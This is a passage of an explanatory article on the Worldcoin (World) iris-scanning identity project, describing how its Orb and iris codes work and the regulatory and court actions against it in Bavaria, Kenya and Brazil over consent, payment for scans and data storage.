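# Worldcoin's iris scans and the governments of Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia

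## How Worldcoin works and how it recruited in poorer countries

Worldcoin is an identity and cryptocurrency project that scans people's irises to certify that each is a human who has signed up only once. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, founded its developer, Tools for Humanity, with Alex Blania. The project tested its scanners on nearly half a million people in about two dozen countries, most of them poor, before launching its cryptocurrency on 24 July 2023. It changed its name to World in 2024. Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia have each suspended or restricted it.

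Worldcoin claims to solve a problem with two parts. A website cannot easily tell whether a visitor is a person or a program, and this gets harder as AI systems get better at passing for people. It also cannot easily tell whether a thousand accounts belong to a thousand people or to one. The second part matters even where no AI is involved, because one person can use many accounts to defraud a service that limits what it gives each person. In a confidential presentation that BuzzFeed News saw, the company wrote, "Ensuring a person is human, unique, and alive is an unsolved problem." Worldcoin calls its solution proof of personhood.

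### From the Orb to the token

The fullest official account of a sign-up is in a December 2024 decision against Worldcoin by the data protection authority of Bavaria, the German state where the project has its European base (BayLDA, 2025).

A new user installs World App, which is also a wallet for the project's token, WLD. The app asks users to confirm that they are at least 18 and to consent to the processing of biometric data, which is data about the body that can identify a person. It also creates a public cryptographic key and a private one that stays on the phone. Then it displays a QR code, which the user holds up to the Orb, a metal sphere with high-resolution cameras. The Orb photographs the face and eyes, and its software checks that a real person is present and is not wearing a contact lens with a false iris pattern.

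The Orb next converts the iris images into an iris code, a string of 0s and 1s that records the texture of the iris. Two photographs of the same eye never give exactly the same code, so the system compares two codes by counting the positions at which they differ, called the Hamming distance. For example, 10110 and 10011 have a Hamming distance of 2. Codes from one person are much closer together than codes from different people.

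The project's servers compare the new code with the codes of everyone who signed up earlier. If they find a close match, the Orb signals an error and the person gets nothing. Otherwise, they store the code for future comparisons and enter the public key on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter. The key is now a valid World ID. The user receives a fixed amount of WLD, with further grants at intervals.

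After that, the user does not need another eye scan. When a website requests proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the user holds one of the registered keys without revealing which one. The blockchain does not store iris codes and the site does not receive the user's name, but BayLDA noted that every use of a World ID sent the user's IP address to Worldcoin.

A person whose password leaks can choose another, but cannot "grow" a new eye, as BayLDA put it. Because users may be as young as 18, the regulator assumed that an iris code needs protection for about 80 years, long enough for laws and governments to change. It worried that a thief could match stolen codes against another biometric system to link a person's records, or plant a code in a police search system as that of a wanted criminal. A partly reconstructed iris image might also reveal a disease such as melanoma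 of the eye. The project called large-scale theft unrealistic and argued that its codes were useless to anyone without an Orb and its unpublished algorithm. BayLDA was not persuaded, because the algorithm is a lightly modified version of the standard one and an approximate copy would be enough.

### The companies and their legal roles

Tools for Humanity is two companies, a US parent (Tools for Humanity Corp) and a German subsidiary in Erlangen (Tools for Humanity GmbH) that develops hardware and software. The Worldcoin Foundation, in the Cayman Islands, took over responsibility for the iris data on launch day. It has its own German subsidiary, Worldcoin Europe GmbH. World Assets Ltd, in the British Virgin Islands, issues the tokens.

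The people who stand beside the Orb usually work for Orb operators, which are independent local businesses under contract, rather than for any of these organizations. According to Worldcoin's website, operators should expect to be paid in WLD. In a sworn statement that appears in a ruling on Kenya Law, one Kenyan operator described itself as an "experiential marketing agency" tasked with recruiting agents to sign people up in malls and other public spaces.

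Data protection law distinguishes between a data controller, which decides why and how to use personal data and is responsible for that use, and a data processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. The Foundation has been the controller since the launch, and Tools for Humanity has been its processor, except for World App, where Tools for Humanity is the controller. This arrangement is awkward for a regulator in Nairobi or Jakarta because the Foundation is in the Cayman Islands, the engineers are in the United States and Germany, and the person operating the Orb works for a third party.

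Two more concepts, valid consent and the data protection impact assessment, recur in every country's case. Consent is valid only if people give it freely and by a clear act, knowing what they are agreeing to, and for biometric data it generally has to be explicit. An inducement (a reward for consenting) can make consent invalid because it is not freely given, and Brazil's regulator based its case on that point. A data protection impact assessment is a written study of the risks to people's data, which an organisation must complete before it starts high-risk processing. These are the terms of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and the laws of Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia have close equivalents.

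### Where the iris codes went

By default, the Orb deletes its photographs after computing the code. Users can also consent to the project keeping encrypted copies of the images, so that it can improve its software and they can avoid a second scan if the algorithm changes.

From the launch until 14 May 2024, the Foundation stored the iris codes as plain text in a database on Amazon's cloud service. World App listed them as data that a user could not delete, because the system can only guarantee that each user is unique if it keeps everyone's code. A person who could erase their code could sign up again and collect another payment, or return as a new person to a website that had banned them.

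The consent form asked users to agree only to the check at sign-up, which took moments. To keep the code indefinitely and compare it with those of all later arrivals, the Foundation relied on its own "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require consent. Few users can have noticed this distinction.

TACEO, a cryptography company that worked on the replacement system, acknowledged that a large collection of real iris codes carried risks even with no names attached. In May 2024 the Worldcoin Foundation announced that it had moved the codes into a system of secure multi-party computation and deleted the originals. Such a system splits each code into pieces, called shares, that reveal nothing on their own. In the simplest scheme of this kind, one company stores a random number a and another stores y − a, where y is a digit of the code. The arithmetic wraps around at a maximum, like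 a clock, so neither number alone reveals y, but the two add up to it.

The two companies can still compare a new code with a stored one without putting the stored code back together. The Hamming distance between a new code x and a stored code y is the sum of x + y − 2xy over all positions. Once x is known, y is only multiplied by fixed numbers, so each company can calculate its part of the sum from its own share, and the two results add up to the distance.

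The Foundation concluded that the shares were anonymous. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so the Foundation argued that it had no obligation to delete anyone's shares. It had offered users a way to erase their iris codes only from 2 April to 8 May 2024.

BayLDA held that the shares were at best pseudonymous, meaning that someone with the right additional information can still connect them to a person. The two companies holding them, Tools for Humanity GmbH and Worldcoin Europe GmbH, both had to follow the Foundation's instructions and both used Amazon's cloud. BayLDA considered this hardly different from one company keeping two databases under two employees. The Foundation pointed to contract clauses that penalised any merging of the shares, but it could waive those penalties itself. BayLDA also argued that calling the shares anonymous is a contradiction even if they are never merged,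 because their purpose is to recognise a person who has been scanned before, and the system does this every day.

BayLDA reprimanded the Foundation for the plain-text storage. It ordered the Foundation to erase all codes and shares collected through the European business up to 13 December 2024, obtain explicit consent for future storage, and give users a way to have their data erased. The Foundation would owe €440,000 in penalty payments if it ignored every order, and BayLDA did not rule out fines as well. BayLDA left complaints about the scanning of minors to separate proceedings (*First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation*, 2024).

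The orders are not binding until the decision is final, and the project appealed. It complained that the GDPR does not clearly define anonymisation, according to DL News' *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin has ‘homework’ to do for GDPR compliance*, while BayLDA's president, Michael Will, feared that clarity could take months or years. Biometric Update reported in July 2025 that the case was still before a Bavarian court, and no later ruling is known.

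Meanwhile, the system has changed. A second version, audited externally in Least Authority's *World* (2024), spread the shares over three parties. In 2025 Worldcoin handed the work to the blockchain company Nethermind and three universities: Erlangen-Nuremberg, KAIST in South Korea and Berkeley. Neither the Foundation nor Tools for Humanity runs any of the computers involved, according to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*. The first version sent each new code in plain text to both companies during the check. The company says in Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) that the 2025 version removes this step.

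This improves protection against theft and weakens part of the Bavarian regulator's reasoning. BayLDA accepted that its conclusion might be different if an independent third party processed some of the shares on its own authority. That would depend on whether the new hosts have such authority or only follow the Foundation's instructions, as the old ones did. The argument from purpose holds either way, because the new system, like the old one, exists to recognise eyes that have been scanned before.

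### The field tests of 2021 and 2022

The Bavarian investigation covered the period from Worldcoin's launch in July 2023 and excluded the earlier development phase. The accusation that Worldcoin exploited poor people began during that phase, with an investigation by Guo and Renaldi that *MIT Technology Review* published in April 2022.

Their account opens in December 2021 in Gunungguruh, a village in the Indonesian province of West Java. The mother of Iyus Ruswandi, a 35-year-old furniture maker, woke him early because a technology company was holding a "social assistance giveaway" at the local Islamic primary school. He joined a long queue, mostly of women, some of whom had waited since six in the morning. The pandemic had hurt incomes, so any help was welcome. Village officials gave out numbered tickets. At the front, Worldcoin's representatives collected email addresses and phone numbers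 and pointed a metal sphere at people's faces. When Ruswandi asked which charity this was, he learned only that they were giving away money, which his mother had already told him.

Similar visits took place on campuses and in markets and metro stations elsewhere. According to Pixel Envy's *Worldcoin’s First Half-Million Test Users Are Treated More Like Unconsenting Subjects*, the reporters found that people were offered cash (often in local currency as well as tokens), AirPods, and promises of future wealth. Some local officials also received payments. Fortune (2023) reported that the investigation found deceptive and exploitative practices in Ghana and Chile as well as Indonesia. According to the technology newsletter Disconnect, an operator in Sudan told the reporters that some of the people he dealt with did not know what a digital currency was. The artist and writer Steyerl writes in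 *Common Sensing* that the investigation also found that workers were exploited and that the company collected more biometric data than it acknowledged.

Ruswandi's experience that morning fails nearly every test of valid consent. He thought it was a charity event, so he could hardly have agreed to the use of his iris data. It is harder to say how typical he was, since reporters' interviews are not a random sample, but Kenyan authorities later recorded similar failures of consent on a larger scale.

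The company described the exercise as the biggest introduction of new people to cryptocurrency so far. It told BuzzFeed News that it would anonymise and delete users' biometrics once it had perfected its systems, but gave no date. When thieves stole operators' login details and World IDs turned up on the black market, it said it had upgraded its security. After putting their findings to Blania, Guo and Renaldi took the harsher view that most of these test users were never the intended customers, and that Worldcoin wanted scans of their eyes to train its neural networks.

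### The project in late 2026

World ID's customers give that reading some support. Nusca (2026) reported in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* that the video-call service Zoom and financial firms including Bain Capital and VanEck adopted World ID in October 2026 to keep out bots and deepfakes. Verified participants on Zoom appear with a small blue badge. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) described new tools for banks and for verifying AI agents, launched at the same time.

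Worldcoin had registered 2.1 million people by the end of July 2023. By July 2026 it had registered more than 18 million, who had used their World IDs for more than 475 million proofs, according to company figures in PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). The biometric database is large, but it covers a small fraction of the billions of people the project was designed for. Growth may be slowing, since Biometric Update had already put the total at nearly 18 million in March.

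Worldcoin's money still comes largely from its token, WLD. The Foundation raised $52.5 million in July 2026 by selling WLD to investors who may not resell it for a year, and it hopes eventually to support itself with fees from applications that use World ID. Its new financial customers plan to keep Orbs in their offices, where employees who have never been scanned can get a scan.

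## Kenya's suspension, parliamentary inquiry and court orders

Kenya's data protection regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), objected to Worldcoin's iris scans in 2022, a year before the launch, and then registered both companies behind them. The government stopped the scans in August 2023. In May 2025 the High Court ruled the scans unlawful and ordered the companies to erase the data. The ODPC confirmed the erasure in January 2026.

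The fullest record of the dispute is Justice Roselyne Aburili's judgment in the High Court of Kenya case *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). It summarises the evidence of the companies, the regulators and the organisations that sued.

### Objections and registrations, 2022–2023

The organisations that sued dated the start of the scans to July 2023, when Worldcoin launched publicly. But Kenya's Communications Authority told the court that Worldcoin was already operating on 31 May 2021, during its field tests. The ODPC discovered this in March 2022. According to *Five Things to Learn from Kenya's Inquiry into Worldcoin's Activities* (Mureithi, 2024), it found out because BuzzFeed News approached it for a story.

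On 19 April 2022 the ODPC asked Tools for Humanity what legal basis it had for collecting the data and how it protected them. The company's lawyers sent a data protection impact assessment on 17 June. The ODPC replied on 23 June that the contracts between the companies were unclear, that the consent to send data abroad was doubtful, and that the company had not properly explained the legal obligations and legitimate interests it relied on. It told the company to restrict processing of data from people in Kenya for 60 days or until the company provided a clear lawful basis. In a letter dated 15 July, Tools for Humanity said it had stopped all Orb sign-ups. It refused to block the app or the operators' portal because it considered a 60-day delay disproportionate.

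Kenyan law requires data controllers and processors to register before handling personal data. The German and US companies both applied in August 2022. On 5 September the ODPC wrote again about the company's legal arguments. It said that each processing activity could have only one legal basis, that an obligation the company expected to have in future did not count, and that less intrusive methods could serve the company's legitimate interest. It asked for a schedule matching each activity to a lawful purpose.

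On 14 September the lawyers emailed to say their clients would go ahead with processing. The next day the ODPC registered the German company as a data controller for 24 months. The US company got its certificate on 18 April 2023, after a delay over a missing income statement. Registration seems to have depended on such paperwork, while the argument about whether the scans were lawful continued in separate letters.

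On 30 May 2023 the ODPC ordered both companies to stop collecting sensitive data immediately and to prove within 14 days that people had validly consented. Tools for Humanity replied on 16 June that facial images were not sensitive data, that its contract with users gave it a lawful basis, and that Orb operators were not data processors because they had no access to the data.

### The launch and the suspension

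Worldcoin launched its token eight weeks after the order to stop and offered each new user in Kenya 25 WLD, worth about 7,000 Kenyan shillings (roughly $50). Large crowds queued at the Kenyatta International Convention Centre in Nairobi, the largest collection site. The value of the offer depended on the day. *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans* (Kagonye, 2026) puts it at 8,200 shillings, while a later court ruling used a token price that would make it worth 4,500.

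More than 350,000 Kenyans had signed up by 2 August, about a sixth of Worldcoin's worldwide total at the time, according to a Reuters figure in Fortune (2023). The figure probably includes people from the field tests, because Fortune counted at least 18 scanning sites in Kenya, and 18 sites would each have had to scan nearly 2,000 people a day to reach 350,000 in the ten days after the launch.

The ODPC warned the public on 28 July to get proper information before giving up personal data. On 2 August the interior ministry halted all Worldcoin activity until government agencies established whether it endangered the public. The ODPC and the Communications Authority also said that paying people for consent bordered on inducement. Worldcoin said it had paused sign-ups "out of an abundance of caution" and to reduce crowds, and would use the time to explain its privacy measures to officials.

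The ministry stopped the scans in a day, which the ODPC had failed to do since May. The data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, later told members of parliament that her office could investigate and issue notices but could not arrest anyone, and she had proposed a "data police".

The ODPC also went to court, and on 14 August Justice Nixon Sifuna barred Tools for Humanity from collecting more data or using what it already had. Kenyans.co.ke's *Court Rules on Kenyans Data Collected by WorldCoin* reports that another judge, Jairus Ngaah, made a similar order later that month in a separate case. The Katiba Institute, a constitutional rights organisation, brought that case with the Law Society of Kenya and others, and it led to the 2025 judgment.

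On 5 September the ODPC cancelled both registrations. The next day it issued an enforcement notice telling the companies to simplify their consent process, keep operators from handling users' phones, and get explicit consent before sending sensitive data abroad. These were conditions for operating lawfully, and the ODPC did not ask the companies to erase any data at this stage.

### The parliamentary inquiry

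The Speaker of the National Assembly gave a special committee 42 days to investigate. The committee questioned officials, Kenyans who had signed up, and three Tools for Humanity executives, including Alex Blania, and presented its report on 28 September 2023. As Mureithi summarises it, the committee found that Tools for Humanity had broken Kenya's data protection, consumer protection and computer misuse laws, and had done business in the country without registering there. The company had also ignored one order to stop in 2022 and two in 2023. The committee also blamed Kenyan law for lacking a proper procedure for vetting local or foreign data controllers.

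According to Vellum's *World Coin verdict*, the committee could not verify the ages of the people scanned, so minors may have been among them. The committee classed the Orb as a telecommunications device that sent data to servers abroad, although it was apparently declared at import as a biometric scanner. It also censured the minister for information and communications, Eliud Owalo, for misleading the country about Worldcoin's status, according to Nation.Africa's *MPs censure CS Eliud Owalo over misleading report on Worldcoin*.

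The committee's most serious accusation was that Worldcoin's activities amounted to "espionage and a threat to statehood", in the words of BitcoinKE's *The Government Should Disable WorldCoin Virtual Platforms and Blacklist IP Addresses*. Neither Mureithi nor Vellum mentions any evidence of spying, and the police investigation the committee requested ended without charges.

Its other recommendations included:

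- blocking Worldcoin's apps and websites, and keeping its staff and Orbs out of Kenya until the country had suitable laws
- rules for cryptocurrency businesses, and an audit of all data controllers and processors, both within six months
- proof of Kenyan company registration from any foreign firm that applies to be a data controller
- a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test new technology under supervision

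The sandbox was the first of these to appear. The Communications Authority told the High Court in December 2023 that it had set one up, but did not credit the committee. Worldcoin's online services were still available to Kenyans when the committee reported, according to IAPP's *Parliament orders halt on Worldcoin's Kenya services*. It is unclear what became of the rest, or whether the National Assembly adopted the report. No motion to adopt it appears in the entries up to 11 October in the National Assembly of Kenya's *Motions Tracker 2023* (2023), and Mureithi could not establish the report's status in April 2024.

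### The preservation order and the criminal investigation

In January 2024 Justice Kanyi Kimondo ordered the two Tools for Humanity companies and Sense Marketing, an Orb operator, to keep all personal data from 19 April 2022 to 8 August 2023. His ruling, in the High Court of Kenya's *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner v Tools for Humanity Corporation (Worldcoin)* (2024), followed a request from the ODPC to preserve the data as evidence.

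Kimondo granted the request but harshly criticized the ODPC. He held that it had registered the German company without proper checks, and that the scans were carried out on the basis of this registration. He called the ODPC's cancellation of the registration a year later "a poor stratagem to cover-up the negligence". By then the ODPC could no longer reach the data. The company's chief legal officer had written that the iris codes were in the United States and the face and iris images in Italy or South Africa, all under the control of the Worldcoin Foundation. The Foundation had not registered in Kenya, and the preservation order did not name it.

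The judge doubted that all participants had given full or informed consent, partly because of the free tokens. But he saw no reason to disbelieve the companies' promise never to sell the data. That view is hard to reconcile with the committee's references to espionage.

The police sent their file to the Director of Public Prosecutions, Renson Ingonga, who closed the case with no further action. Sharp Daily reported in June 2024 that this opened the way for Worldcoin's return. The decision removed the threat of prosecution, but the companies still had no registration and the Katiba Institute's case was still pending.

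### The judgment of May 2025

The companies first argued that the court should not hear that case. None of the five organisations was itself a Worldcoin user, and the companies said they should have gone to the ODPC before going to court. Justice Aburili held that this remedy was not open to the organisations, because the Data Protection Act lets only the people whose data are at issue complain to the ODPC. Kenya's constitution lets anyone sue in the public interest. She also held that a court can review a private company's acts if the company has violated constitutional rights. A civil society group in Kenya can therefore challenge a biometric project without finding a user willing to sue.

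On the merits, the judge agreed with the ODPC on almost everything. She found that the companies had failed to conduct an impact assessment. They replied that they had filed one in June 2022 and updated it in September 2023, and that nobody had identified a specific deficiency. The assessment was due before the scans began, and the companies filed it more than a year after. They had a point about the wording of the finding, since an assessment existed and the ODPC's complaint was that it was inadequate. For the period after the filing, the finding rests on the ODPC's opinion, which the judge accepted without analysing the document herself.

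She also found that the companies had begun collecting data without registering. Both Tools for Humanity companies did so in 2021, although she did not discuss whether they could have registered then, before Kenya's registration rules took effect. Both had certificates by the launch, but the Foundation, which took control of the iris data that day, did not. The companies said that it had applied in July 2023 and was awaiting approval, but the law requires registration, not just an application, before processing. Platinum De Plus, an Orb operator that the organisations also sued, had not registered either. It said it only did marketing, but a government investigation concluded that it had collected personal data.

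The judge was especially indignant about the lawyers' email of 14 September 2022, which she called "utter defiance" of the ODPC's June directive. Kimondo's 2024 ruling quotes the directive at greater length. In that version, the restriction lasted until 60 days had passed or the company had provided a lawful basis, "whichever is later". The email came after 83 days, but the company still needed a clear lawful basis. The ODPC's letter of 5 September had just rejected two of its arguments and asked for the schedule of lawful purposes, which the company did not send until 10 November. The judge's own summary of the directive doesn't support her criticism, because it describes a restriction that would end when either condition was met.

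The email announced a breach, but the ODPC undermined its own directive by registering the German company the next day. The launch is better evidence of defiance because it followed an order to stop immediately, with no time limit, and Tools for Humanity had replied to that order with legal arguments.

The judge reasoned that the tokens offered as payment could be an irresistible incentive, especially for vulnerable people who knew little about their privacy rights. Such people might feel they had to agree to get the reward, so in her view their consent was not free. She also considered it uninformed, because she saw no evidence that the companies had adequately explained the long-term risks. She concluded that the project had sidestepped the law by "luring desperate and poor Kenyans".

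The companies maintained that participation was voluntary and informed, and they denied exchanging any government-issued currency for data. That denial did not cover the tokens, which the parliamentary committee found recipients converted into a dollar-linked cryptocurrency and then into shillings.

Her argument about payment is more tentative than her conclusion. She wrote that the tokens raised "questions" and that people "might feel" pressure, but she cited no testimony from anyone who had signed up. She also criticised incentives offered "without adequate transparency", which suggests a reward might be acceptable if users understood the bargain. The evidence about the operators is stronger. The government investigation found that some Worldcoin staff had installed the app for users and accepted the terms on their behalf. Users who never saw the terms did not agree to them, whether or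 not they were paid. The ODPC added that operators earned money for each person they enrolled, which gave them a reason to hurry.

Even users who read the form had little choice, because it asked for a single consent to several uses of their data, including comparing identifiers, training AI models on iris images and training staff. Kenyan regulations require a separate consent for each use. The judgment records no specific answer to this from Tools for Humanity. Platinum De Plus said that users could withdraw consent and delete their data, but World App did not let them delete their iris codes.

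Aburili read the Act as forbidding transfers of data abroad unless the data commissioner has found that the receiving country protects data adequately. The ODPC described a looser rule, under which consent and suitable safeguards could be enough. The companies failed on either reading, because the court had found the consent invalid and the ODPC said they had never shown it adequate safeguards.

The last ground was that the Orb lacked type approval, the official clearance that Kenya requires for communications equipment. The companies said that the Orb did not need approval and that no guidelines required it. The judge sided with the Communications Authority, which had received no application. The Authority had also told her that it was unaware of Worldcoin's activities, two years after they began in Nairobi's malls and other public places.

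### The orders and the erasure

The court made three orders against the two Tools for Humanity companies, the Foundation, World Assets and Platinum De Plus:

- They may not collect, process or transfer biometric data collected in Kenya with the Orb without an adequate impact assessment, or on the basis of consent induced by cryptocurrency. The Foundation, World Assets and Platinum De Plus must also register first.
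- The court quashed Worldcoin's decision to collect, process or transfer the data under those conditions.
- They had to permanently erase the biometric data they had collected from people in Kenya with the Orb, within seven days and under the data commissioner's supervision.

The ban is therefore conditional, and Worldcoin could return with a proper assessment, valid registrations and no offer of tokens for consent. The order mentions only cryptocurrency, so a payment in shillings would not breach its literal terms, though it would conflict with the judge's reasoning about free consent. The registration condition omits the Tools for Humanity companies, even though the ODPC had cancelled their certificates. The judge had adopted the wording of the original August 2023 request, which appears in the High Court of Kenya's signed judgment, *Republic versus Tools for Humanity Corporation (US)*.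 Both Tools for Humanity companies would still have to register again under the Act.

The judge declined two of the organisations' requests. The first was for an order cancelling the registration certificates, which the ODPC had already cancelled. The second was to require the government to issue guidelines on the commercial use of personal data within 12 months. She refused the second because the ODPC had shown that it was working on legislation and that the Act itself needed amending. She awarded no costs to either side, and her orders included no fine and no compensation for the people scanned.

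The deadline for erasure was 12 May 2025. That month, Kassait told a parliamentary committee that her office had engaged with Worldcoin to ensure the deletion. The ODPC did not publicly confirm it until a notice dated 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the judgment, according to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026). In the notice, which Kagonye quotes, the ODPC said that the data controller "has deleted all biometric data previously collected from Kenyan citizens". It is unclear when the data was deleted, and therefore whether the companies met the deadline. It is also unclear how the ODPC checked servers outside Kenya, and whether the deletion covered the shares into which the Foundation had split users' iris codes in 2024.

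It is unclear whether the companies appealed. Now that the data are gone, an appeal could help them mainly by loosening the conditions on future scans. It is also unclear whether Worldcoin is scanning anyone in Kenya in 2026. The two certificates would have expired by April 2025 even if the ODPC had not cancelled them, so the companies would need new registrations to return lawfully. These would have to come from the ODPC, which Kimondo criticised for granting the old ones too easily.

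## Brazil's ban on paying for iris scans, and the charge of exploitation

In January 2025, Brazil's national data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Tools for Humanity to stop paying people for Worldcoin iris scans. Over the next seven months, the agency rejected an appeal and two redesigned payment schemes. The company stopped scanning in Brazil, although the ANPD has never forbidden it to scan people without paying them.

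### The order against payment

The ANPD opened its investigation on 11 November 2024, the same month the company began trading tokens for scans in São Paulo. It set out to examine the company's transparency, legal basis, security and handling of children's data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority announced an investigation into Tools for Humanity*.

On 24 January 2025 the ANPD announced that the company must stop giving WLD or any other compensation for World IDs created by scanning irises in Brazil. The company also had to name on its website the person responsible for its data processing, as The Record's *Brazil bans iris scan company co-founded by Sam Altman from paying citizens* reports.

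Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD) requires consent to be "free, informed and unequivocal" and given "for a specified purpose". The ANPD's main objection was that consent is not free when it is paid for, especially where "potential vulnerability and insufficiency make the weight of the payment offered even greater". "Insufficiency" translates a Brazilian legal term for the position of a party with less money or knowledge than the other.

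Miriam Wimmer, the director who handled the company's appeal, developed this argument in a vote that her colleague Sabbat (2025) quotes in *VOTO Nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD*. She wrote that money was often a person's main or only reason for being scanned, so people gave little thought to the risks or even the purpose. She added that the more urgent someone's needs are, the more compelled they may feel to agree. She also doubted that the consent was informed, because many people seemed not to know that the company was building a global digital identity.

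The company said it complied with all Brazilian laws and that inaccurate reports and social media had given the ANPD false information. It appealed on 27 January. The ANPD's head of enforcement suspended the order during the appeal, so payments could continue until the board rejected the appeal on 10 February. All four directors voted against the company, according to the ANPD's minutes, *ATA DE CIRCUITO DELIBERATIVO Nº 3/2025* (2025). The directors also refused its request for 45 more days to change the app, because the company could stop paying in other ways, such as postponing new appointments. The crypto news site BitNotícias reports that the company then paused its scans "voluntarily and temporarily".

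### Two attempts to keep paying

On 6 March the company told the ANPD that it would resume scanning on 25 March with a different payment process. Shop staff would no longer explain the tokens or help people claim them. Users would have to install a separate mini-app to claim the tokens, and would receive them gradually as they used the service. The company would also change its legal basis from consent to a provision of the LGPD that covers fraud prevention and users' security in electronic identification.

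Miola (2025), in *VOTO Nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD*, rejected both changes. Users would still get paid, and the ANPD had ordered the company to suspend payment, not to put a "layer of distance" between payment and scan. The new legal basis covered the same data, processing and purpose as before, and only the ANPD's order was new. The company had described consent as the most protective basis for users, so by its own account the switch would protect them less. The board agreed on 24 March and set a fine of 50,000 reais for each day that the company scanned people on these terms, up to a legal limit of 50 million reais.

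The threatened fine was small, though Miola reserved the option of raising it. The company had scanned roughly 4,000 people a day in São Paulo, so at the same pace the fine would have cost it about 12 reais a person, compared with the 600 or so that each person received in tokens.

In May the company proposed a referral scheme. People would get nothing for their own scan, but after 24 hours they could invite friends and earn WLD for each one who had a scan. The ANPD's inspectors considered this compatible with the order because it seemed to break the direct link between scan and reward. The board overruled them. Sabbat argued that the money still depended entirely on collecting new people's biometric data, so the company had changed only the form of the payment. Digital Policy Alert's *Board of Directors of the National Data Protection Authority upheld order* dates the decision to 6 August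 2025.

Sabbat's conclusion is easier to defend than the inspectors'. Under the scheme, people would still start earning by getting scanned, and everyone scanned would have a financial reason to play down the risks to friends and family. Kenya's Orb operators had a similar incentive because they were paid per enrolment.

Sabbat stressed that the ANPD had not prohibited the company's activities or its processing of data, and the company acknowledged this in its letter. But in March it had complained that the order made it unworkable to obtain consent in a way "compatible with the company's strategy", which suggests that it did not expect enough people to come for the World ID alone.

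### The position in 2026

All these decisions were precautionary. As far as is known, the ANPD has not yet ruled on whether the consent it questioned was valid, and its ban on payment still appears to be in force.

São Paulo's city council began its own inquiry in May 2025. Paschoal (2025), the councillor who requested and chaired it, objected that a foreign company was using its own currency to buy citizens' identification. In April 2026, all seven members of the inquiry approved a final report, which found that consent was flawed and that people had not been told enough about the risks, according to Correio da Manhã's *CPI da Íris aprova relatório final e aponta irregularidades em coletas* (2026).

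State prosecutors used the report to sue Tools for Humanity and Amazon's Brazilian cloud subsidiary in July 2026. As Albuquerque (2026) reports in *Ministério Público processa empresas por escaneamento de íris*, they want a permanent ban on paid iris scans, the irreversible deletion of the data and at least R$240 million in collective damages, equal to R$600 for each of 400,000 people. They also allege that Tools for Humanity kept rewarding scans through benefits in World App after the ANPD's ban. The ANPD's inspectors concluded in February 2025 that the company was complying, so the prosecutors will have to point to later conduct or benefits that the inspectors missed.

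According to Gonçalves (2026), in *MP processa empresa de escaneamento de irís por práticas abusivas*, the company said in its defence that it keeps no biometric databases of Brazilians, and that the fragments of data it sends to academic institutions abroad are not retained after verification. But Worldcoin cannot detect repeat sign-ups without keeping some data from earlier scans, and in 2025 the company told reporters that universities and other third parties stored the anonymised data.

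### Who signed up, and why

By the company's count, at least 400,000 São Paulo residents, roughly 3.5% of the city's population, had their irises scanned between November 2024 and February 2025. Each received about 600 reais ($105) in WLD. Local people called this *venda do olho*, "selling the eye", according to A Gazeta do Amapá. Sabbat noted that the shops were concentrated in outlying districts and places with many low-income passers-by. The prosecutors add that many were near metro stations and Poupatempo centres, where people go for official documents.

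Ferreira and do Carmo (2025), in *‘I sold my iris; now what?’*, interviewed some of these people and changed their names. Débora, 51, saw a chance to start investing in cryptocurrency. Her son Bruno, 26, already had other digital wallets and saw nothing unusual in an iris scan, since banks and phones use similar checks. Gisele, who went with her two daughters, had read about the project and wondered why anyone would pay for such data. "The truth is, most people do it for the money," she said.

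A person of about 60 in Heliópolis, one of the city's largest favelas, had also been scanned for the money, but had no idea what the company did. When do Carmo visited the shop there, an employee led her towards the scanner before she could raise her concerns. She refused the scan.

The interviews show that some people who signed up were informed adults with a plan for the money, while others did not understand what they were agreeing to. There were too few interviews to tell how common each attitude was.

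### What the payments were worth

Brazil's national minimum wage was 1,518 reais a month from January 2025, so 600 reais was about 40% of it. The prosecutors' range of 300 to 700 reais was 20% to 46% of the monthly minimum.

In August 2023, the monthly minimum wage for a general labourer in Nairobi was about 15,200 shillings before housing allowance. Worldcoin's tokens, worth 7,000 shillings at launch, came to 46% of that wage and 86% of the minimum in rural areas, which was about 8,100 shillings. The Brazilian payment was worth twice as much in dollars, but the Kenyan one was slightly larger relative to the local minimum wage.

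These are large sums for a few minutes' effort. The company paid São Paulo's users part of their tokens after the scan and the rest monthly over a year, so they did not get 600 reais on the day. The company said it had never promised any value in reais.

### Deception, pressure and price

The charge that Worldcoin exploited poor people combines three claims: that it deceived them, that the money overrode their judgment, and that it paid them too little for something valuable.

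To show deception, a critic needs evidence of what people were told and whether the truth would have changed their minds. The evidence is strongest for the field tests, where villagers in Indonesia thought they were attending a charity giveaway, and for Kenya, where some staff accepted the terms on users' behalf. The evidence from São Paulo is mixed. Gisele had done her research, and the shop the reporters visited in Santo Amaro showed customers a video first. But the company had already scanned 400,000 people by March 2025, when the improvements it offered the ANPD included showing Brazilians its websites in Portuguese by default.

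The company also told the reporters that it did "not store any personal data, including iris data". That is true only if the stored fragments are anonymous, which the Bavarian regulator had denied in December 2024, while the São Paulo shops were busy. The company was appealing and was entitled to maintain its position, but customers who heard only its statement did not learn that the claim was disputed.

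The claim about judgment is harder to establish. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who wrote about exploitation and about paying volunteers in medical research, distinguished offers that change someone's decision, as almost any wage does, from offers that distort their thinking. On this view, an inducement is undue if it makes people misjudge the risks. When Scott Halpern and colleagues asked patients about hypothetical drug trials in 2004, higher payments made them more willing to join, but there was no sign that the money made them discount the risks.

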